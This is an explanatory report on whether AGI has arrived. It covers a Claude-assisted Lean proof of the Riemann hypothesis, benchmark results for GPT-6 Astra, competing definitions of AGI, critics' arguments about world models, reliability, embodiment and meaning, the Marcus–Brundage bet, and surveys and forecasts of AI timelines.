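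The zeros determine how far the primes stray from their expected frequency. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, while a method due to Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627, which is 129 too many (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is one million.

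Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof for about six weeks with an internal version of the company's model, Claude. He started from a comparable but easier result that Sergei Stepanov proved in 1969. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. By his account, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude did much of the hardest work, including the crucial steps. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

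According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea of the proof is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but cannot be large. These two properties conflict. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 in size must be zero. Mathematicians can use such conflicts to derive limits on quantities they cannot calculate directly.

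Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the *kernel* confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel is conventional, strictly logical software that works differently from a language model. It would reject a plausible but invalid argument from Claude. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

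A kernel cannot check whether the theorem at the top of the file is really the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran it through several checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

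Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. The shorter version also passed independent checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the basic argument in 15 steps. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account for human readers on 2 December.

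After so many checks, it is reasonable to treat the hypothesis as proved. But James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, said that nobody yet fully understood the proof, and Root.cz found that the long written versions, which AI helped to prepare, still lacked a complete independent review. The proof also covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to further functions, but its proof assumes three outside theorems, and reviewers still have to check that the theorems are stated correctly.

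The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its conditions include an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alessandro Maria Masullo has released a separate 900-page draft proof that he wrote without AI, but it still has gaps. The 250,000-page length that many reports give for a written version of Alpöge's proof was a joke, for which he apologised.

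Forecasters had not expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Supporters of the near-term view can fairly say that experts underestimated AI in mathematics and may be underestimating it elsewhere.

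But in mathematics, a system can use Lean to check whether an argument is valid, as many times as it needs to. Few other activities allow this kind of checking. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. A companion gets no error message when it says the wrong thing to a grieving user, who may simply stop talking.

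### Proposed tests of general intelligence

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

The oldest test on the list is the Turing test. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from its design. For both tests, the AGI Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. GPT-4.5 had already passed a five-minute version of the Turing test.

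Other proposed tests require more than conversation. In the coffee test, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. In the robot student test, it has to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and in the employment test, it has to do ordinary people's jobs. Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society concludes that Astra's results bear on several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody has tested it directly on others. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, does not regard Astra's high score on it as proof of AGI.

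The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. Nobody has shown that a single system has both Astra's computer skills and the mathematical ability behind Claude's proof.

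### What Hassabis thinks is missing

In an April 2026 interview, Hassabis said that current AI lacks continual learning, memory and reasoning, and needs to be more consistent. His optimism about when general intelligence will arrive therefore rests on expecting researchers to solve these problems soon.

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence of AI's reasoning ability. But Hassabis complained that models which solve difficult problems still make elementary mistakes, and a Lean proof doesn't show that they have stopped. A model can make thousands of bad attempts before it finds a proof, and the checker will reject them all, whereas in conversation the user hears the mistakes.

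The proof is even weaker evidence of memory and continual learning, because Claude could have found it without retaining anything it learned to use in its next project. Tom's Guide describes assistants that still lose track of important information in long conversations.

### Which definitions the evidence meets

AGI has arrived under at least one published definition. In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges that Astra has reached the first of four stages. Forrester credits Astra with building tools because it wrote its own software libraries while playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It finds that Astra only just qualifies on learning, because it loses what it learns when the session ends. Collaboration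 is the weakest of the three, since today's models do not adapt to a person's preferences over months.

Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in advance. But its first stage requires only that a system work well within one domain under close supervision, which leaves out most of what people mean by "general". A company could reasonably use the label to plan its purchases, but someone considering a conversational companion would learn very little from it.

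Brockman's sense of AGI, software that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, is harder to judge because he set no success rate. Astra can attempt most such tasks, but its score of 41.4% on workflows suggests that it cannot yet do many of them unsupervised. OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, requiring a system to outperform people at most valuable work. Astra's scores on office tasks are percentages of tasks completed, and they cannot show whether it outperforms people without human results on the same tasks.

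Astra gets mixed results under the definitions that refer to human abilities. It may well count as Competent AGI on the scale by Morris and colleagues, but there is no standard set of tasks to settle the question. Minimal AGI is harder to claim because it allows few exceptions. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he strongly doubts that Astra can do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can.

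Musk's claim has the least support. A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician is superhuman at mathematics, as AlphaFold is at predicting protein structures, but that alone doesn't make it superhuman in general.

The forecasts for 2027 to 2029 are easier to defend than the claims that AGI is already here. Anyone who doubted at the start of 2026 that AI would advance quickly in mathematics would have been badly wrong. But for the forecasts to come true, memory and lasting learning must also improve quickly. Developers can use Lean to check mathematical proofs, but they have no equivalent for checking whether a system has learned the right things about a person over a year.

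## The view that current methods lack something essential

Some researchers accept the results of 2026 and still think that language models lack something that more data and computing power won't supply. They disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks it is a model of the physical world, and Gary Marcus thinks it is reliability in unfamiliar cases. Melanie Mitchell doubts that a mind can do without a body and a social life, Emily Bender says the models have no access to meaning, and Andrej Karpathy points out that they don't keep learning. Any of these claims could be wrong without affecting the others. For instance, an AI might learn quickly from a few examples and still be unable to cook.

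### Predicting words and predicting the world

LeCun won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to develop an alternative to language models. At Davos in January 2026, he said that language models have done so well because language is easy (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The physical world is harder, and a system that acts in it has to predict what its actions will cause. LeCun doesn't believe training on text can teach this. He does expect language models to become more useful for writing code (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

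LeCun used driving to make this argument in a reply to Elon Musk on 22 November 2026, which NDTV quotes in full. Most 17-year-olds, he wrote, learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. The industry has billions of hours of driving data but no level-5 car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training.

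One reader answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a good objection to the figure of 20 hours. By that age a person has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours and has spent much of that time watching things move, stop and collide. Still, a billion hours is 10,000 times as many, and she spent hardly any of her hours practicing driving. If she learned how objects behave from ordinary life and then applied that knowledge to a car, she has the ability LeCun wants to give machines. The objection makes his comparison a poor measure of learning speed, but it supports his case for learning about the world first. Another reader pointed out that driverless taxis already carry passengers.

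LeCun's alternative is a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, including what will happen if the system takes a certain action. The obvious way to train one is to have it predict every pixel of the next frame of a video. Most pixels are both unpredictable and unimportant, however. As a car approaches a red light, nobody can say how each leaf behind it will move. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* therefore proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the scene:

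1. An encoder network turns the current video, x, into a list of numbers, s(x), that represents the state of the scene.
2. An encoder does the same for the video that follows, y, which gives s(y).
3. A predictor network takes s(x) and an action, a, and produces a guess at the next state, P(s(x), a).
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the guess and s(y).

Because training compares summaries rather than pixels, the encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the car's position and speed. But it could also give every video the same summary, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. The designers have to prevent this, for example by penalising summaries that vary too little from one video to another.

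The trained model can then plan toward a goal. It predicts the outcomes of many sequences of actions, picks the one that ends nearest the goal, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. A language model can also write out a plan before acting, but its design doesn't require it to predict the outcome of each step.

The idea has had some early success. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan simple movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down, for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, though an eight-year-old can do far more. AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion but, according to The News International, LeCun has given no date for its first model.

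LeCun's claims about what text cannot teach have not held up. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this from text. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun has not softened his view since. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called language models a dead end in July 2026.

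An experiment with the board game Othello also counts against the strong form of his claim. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network of the same type as a language model only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They could still read the contents of nearly every square from the network's internal activity. When they changed this internal record, the network's next moves changed to suit the altered board. So a network can form a model of a small world by predicting sequences. But a kitchen has no fixed squares or exact rules, and LeCun may still be right that text is a poor way to learn to move around in one.

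This argument matters less for a companion that only talks than for a household robot. The companion still has to know that a user with a broken wrist will struggle to open a jar, but people often write about things like that.

### Unreliability in unfamiliar cases

Marcus's objection applies to conversation as much as to robots. He thinks language models do well on cases that resemble their training and fail unpredictably on others, so a high average score hides the failures. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute a *Nature* essay that declared AGI achieved. They use Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. In their view, benchmark scores are weak evidence of this ability, because a model can reach the right answer by the wrong process.

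A classic example cited for this view is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could also sort new photographs, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. A more recent example is a study by Loru and colleagues (2025), who had people and language models judge the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models usually answered confidently, even if the input warned of the uncertainty. An AI companion that does this might read a one-word message such as "Fine" and conclude that the user is angry with her sister.

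Small error rates also become serious in long tasks. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts the same pattern for certain large software tasks whose results are easy to check. By the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at jobs that would take a person years or decades, but 90% of the time only at jobs that would take roughly hours or days.

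Checking changes this arithmetic, because a system that catches a mistake can go back and correct it. Marcus explains the Riemann proof this way in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He calls the result amazing but says it depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which holds over two million lines of mathematics that people formalised over many years. He compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. He also says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

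Marcus is less convincing when he says that real AGI would not have needed Levent Alpöge to guide it. A doctoral student whose supervisor chose the topic still has general intelligence. Other results also seem to have needed less guidance. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI's October release solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average of three hours of computing per problem.

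Others agree that checking made the difference but draw the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, which includes making AI better at building AI. If so, progress on checkable problems could help researchers with uncheckable ones, though nobody has yet shown that it would for conversation.

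Marcus's record is mixed. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Marcus's published lists of GPT models' mistakes and found that later versions soon stopped making most of them, according to *Gary Marcus*, an index of Alexander's writing on him. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Few people would conclude from her mistakes that she has no understanding of the world. In 2025 Alexander announced that he had won a bet that image generators would learn to follow odd, detailed requests, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Marcus called the post a "straw man" that did not engage fully with the case against current methods.

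Marcus could fairly answer that fixing the mistakes on a list doesn't remove a model's tendency to make new ones. But each round of fixes makes it harder to argue that a particular kind of mistake is permanent.

He recommends *neurosymbolic AI*, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and he argued for it again in *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*. The proof supports his recommendation because Claude and Lean fit that description quite well. Claude, a neural network, proposes steps, and Lean, a rule-based program, checks them.

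### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus also made his doubts testable by publishing a bet with Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* proposes ten tests of generality, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
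| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-standard books, write Oscar-standard screenplays and make Nobel-standard discoveries, all with little or no human help; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Ten separate systems would not count, although some tailoring to each task is allowed. The suggested limit per task is about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in a stranger's kitchen, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

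Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. To break even on average, Brundage needed a 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, chance of winning, so the bet made sense for him only if he was very confident. Both men have since promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the right to choose the charity.

The bet is still open. Early on, forecasters favoured Marcus, with 54 of them giving him an 83% chance of winning in January 2025 on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They still expected AI to manage some of the tasks. On related questions, forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs. Marcus forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

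Marcus is still more likely to win the bet. The proof task now looks achievable, though the agreed test covers 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and allows no failures. Progress in coding has also helped Brundage, but the bet requires AI to code "reliably", a higher standard than Redwood Research's "often". His chances look worst on the books and screenplays. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz judged in *AI #196* that AI was still "remarkably bad" at writing. If AI fails at both, Brundage has to win all eight of the other tasks, including a Nobel-standard discovery with little or no human help. The Riemann proof probably wouldn't qualify because Alpöge guided it.

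A win for Marcus would not show that minimal AGI is far off, because a typical person can't write a Pulitzer-standard book. The film and novel tasks are the closest to what a companion does, because following a story requires a system to work out what people want and notice when that changes.

### Minds without bodies or other people

The bet and the scale by Morris and colleagues both leave out physical tasks. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that cognitive ability can be neatly separated from physical and social life. Her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* describes four fallacies of AI research, including the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She draws on studies of *embodied cognition*, which suggest that people's concepts grow out of perception, movement and feeling. In her view, emotions and culture help determine what people want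 and how they reason, and she finds no reason in psychology to think that a purely rational part of the mind could work without them.

If she is right, a definition of AGI that leaves out the body describes a different goal, not just an easier one. A profile of ten separate faculties could also mislead, since weak social understanding might affect how well a system reasons about anything involving people.

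Mitchell also warns against treating every advance on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. She repeats a joke by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

The mathematics AI did in 2026 shows that at least one highly valued kind of thinking is possible without a body. People with severe paralysis also reason as well as anyone else, although they have had senses and other people around them since birth. What is true of people may not apply to machines, as with Fourati's argument against averaging.

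Mitchell's argument is more persuasive about companionship than about theorems. An elderly woman who says the stairs are "getting longer" is probably talking about her knees, and perhaps about her fear of having to leave her house. A model may have read enough similar remarks to understand her. Researchers don't yet know whether reading is enough, but they can investigate by testing how systems respond to such remarks, without first settling what a mind requires.

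### Form and meaning

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define *form* as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and *meaning* as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, that pairs expressions (E) with the communicative intents (I) people use them to convey. To understand an expression is to get from it to the intent. A system trained only on form is given the expressions but not the intents they are paired with.

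"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, and illustrates this with a story. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It copes well with small talk. Then the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it has no useful answer.

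Until then the conversation seems to make sense, but Bender and Koller say that the person on the island is supplying the meaning. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues similarly described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, with no reference to meaning. Joseph Weizenbaum had already noticed that ELIZA's users supplied the meaning in their conversations with it.

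Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got nonsense. Present-day chatbots give sensible advice because their training data includes a great deal about bears. This suggests that the octopus fails because nobody on the cable mentioned bears, not because it lacks a grasp of meaning. Many current models also train on images and sound, so the argument about systems trained only on form no longer fully applies to them.

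The Riemann proof is harder to explain by saying that readers supply the meaning, because Lean's kernel checks proofs by fixed rules, regardless of what Claude meant. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) used Bender's phrase as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then had to add a note for readers who took it seriously.

Bender can still answer that the kernel checks only form. A Lean proof is valid whether or not anyone knows what the symbols stand for, so a machine that handles form extremely well should be able to write one. The proof shows that the order in Claude's output is real rather than imagined by readers, but not that Claude understands a grieving user. To show that, researchers would have to test whether Claude's replies fit what she means when her words alone are a poor guide.

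### Learning from little and remembering it

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts much more of the current approach than Bender does. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that current systems lack continual learning, so a user can't tell them something and expect them to remember it.

A related complaint is that current systems have low *sample efficiency*, meaning that they learn little from a given amount of experience. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion fragments of text, roughly 100,000 times as much. People who consider this gap fundamental argue that companies cannot close it with more data, because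 many skills leave few records. Therapists, for example, rarely publish recordings of their sessions.

Words are only part of a child's experience, though. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through her eyes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He assumes she has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in 2 million bytes a second. The comparison is rough because much of what she sees is repetitive, but the gap is far smaller than 100,000 to one.

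One can also compare a model's training to evolution and childhood together, and its context window to the teenager's 20 hours of driving practice. Models often pick up a new task from a few examples in the window. AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. At least some of the apparent inability to learn therefore comes from software that discards the model's earlier reasoning.

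Other evidence supports Karpathy. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a July 2026 test that uses a complex board game to measure whether AI improves with experience. The results suggested that it struggles to. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thought they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, 2026). His remark about breakthroughs was out of date within six months, at least in mathematics.

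An ability that AI lacks today won't necessarily take long to develop. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, on-the-spot reasoning improved greatly after developers learned to train models on problems with checkable answers. Kahn reports that Demis Hassabis, whose list of gaps overlaps with Karpathy's, told a Davos audience that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". Hassabis and Karpathy differ mainly on how soon researchers will make those breakthroughs. LeCun has said his own plan could take five to ten years if everything went well, which he thought unlikely.

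## The view that it will take decades, and what surveys show

Someone can expect AI to keep improving quickly and still think AGI will take decades, because many people take AGI to mean machines that can replace humans in nearly all work. A system that proves theorems and books tennis courts is still far from that, since it would also have to run a nursery, repair a boiler and manage a warehouse, cheaply enough for employers to want it.

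### Bottlenecks outside software

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, thinks AI will probably matter as much as the industrial revolution did. But in Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he rejects the growth rates that many people in Silicon Valley predict. AI may invent many cancer drugs, he says, but each one still has to go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve, patients would still wait eight years even if AI discovered it instantly.

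Garicano adds that translators, customer service agents and programmers had not lost their jobs in large numbers by the time he spoke. This is weak evidence about the next ten years, since employers may be slow to reorganise work around a new tool.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. How quickly an employer adopts AI depends on more than its capability. He takes the prospect of self-improving AI seriously but doesn't think even that would end human work overnight.

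Few of these bottlenecks would delay a good companion. A companion app doesn't need a clinical trial, and a company can release it to millions of people in a day. Even if full automation is decades away, good companions could arrive much sooner.

### Slowing returns to computing power

Much of AI's progress has come from using more computing power, and each further step costs more than the last. If capability rises by one unit each time computing power triples, a company that triples it every year gains one unit a year. But if a training run costs $10 billion now, five more triplings would raise the cost to $2.43 trillion at constant prices, which no company could afford. If growth in computing power then fell to 20% a year, the next unit would take about six years (log 3 / log 1.2).

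Investment probably can't keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030. Either AI becomes good enough by then to speed up its own development, or progress is likely to slow a great deal. This is why the same forecaster can think AGI might arrive in three years or take thirty.

Better algorithms could make up some of the shortfall by getting more out of the same chips. The biggest disagreement between people who expect AGI soon and people who don't is over how large these gains can get.

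### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come before then as after. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will take over the whole process of AI research in 2027, but says it could be 2028 or 2029.

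They disagree mainly about a *software-only singularity*, a scenario in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed but AI finds more efficient ways to use them. The improved AI then does better research, which makes it more efficient again. Erdil describes this as perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how hard new ideas are to find. In a simple model, the amount of research AI does each month is proportional to its efficiency. If doubling the total research done so far makes AI four times as efficient, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and progress explodes. If it makes AI only 1.4 times as efficient, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. The model is biased toward an explosion because it ignores experiments, which need chips no matter how clever the researcher is.

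Erdil gives a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance in the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't support more. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He accepts that current systems need too much data to learn, but he expects this weakness and others to disappear fairly quickly once AI is doing the research.

According to Patel's summary, the two men agree that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge. They also agree that even Erdil's odds are high enough that society needs a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. They disagree about how well very powerful AI would treat people.

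Their dates refer to different events, so they disagree less than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests. AI could take over AI research years before machines can do every job. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion, expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He has argued for a year and a half that the models are less productive because they learn poorly.

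Erdil used to expect a much longer wait. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AGI would take another three decades. He also debated Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's estimate as 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett's as 10 to 15, though its poster had not listened to the recording and could not vouch for the summary's accuracy. It attributes the difference to *agency*, the ability to pursue goals in the world, which Erdil considered much harder to build than specialised intelligence. These estimates may not refer to the same event as his 2040 date, but his view has clearly moved closer to those of the people he was arguing against.

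Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters, still predicts rapid progress in areas where AI has been weak. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed.

### AI Futures' changing dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, although its median dates were later. In December 2025, it moved its dates later. Kokotajlo said "around 2030", and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

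The group's forecasts first relied on time horizons, the length of the tasks a model can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted in August that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would. The group now prefers *coding uplift*, which is how many times as fast programmers at AI companies work with AI as without it. They estimate how long it takes for the uplift minus 1 to double, then extend the trend. For example, if programmers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the next three doublings would bring them to 2, 3 and 5 times their speed without it.

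In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than compete with the world's best human team but no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

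They changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR thinks Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

This is important evidence, but it is one estimate about one company, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also takes seriously the possibility of superintelligence in 2027, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people are overreacting. AI Futures deserves credit for publishing its reasoning and its reversals, but its dates have moved by years in both directions since April 2025 and will probably move again.

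### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about these dates since 2016. It collected answers for its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

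The survey asks about two milestones defined by AI Impacts. *High-level machine intelligence* is AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* is the point at which, for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which researchers thought each milestone had a 50% chance of arriving. Its 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

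| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for occupations, in the right-hand column, should therefore be no later than the date for tasks beside it, but in the latest round it is 56 years later. AI Impacts put the two questions to different respondents, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

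AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the way it asked the questions may explain part of it. One possibility is that "every task" sounds like a technical problem, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons, judges and priests. Both definitions concern what machines could do, so the explanation cannot be that one question is about adoption, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes it that way.

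Forecasts also depend on how the survey question is framed. Researchers can ask for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, or for the chance that it will arrive by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can shift the predicted date by 10 to 15 years.

To get one forecast, the organisers fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so a headline of "2042" is less exact than it looks. The direction of change is clearer, since both dates moved earlier in each of the last two rounds.

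The respondents also answered before GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical results of 2026. Their dates might well be earlier now.

### An 80% chance and a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more recent survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists (fewer than a quarter), 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers.

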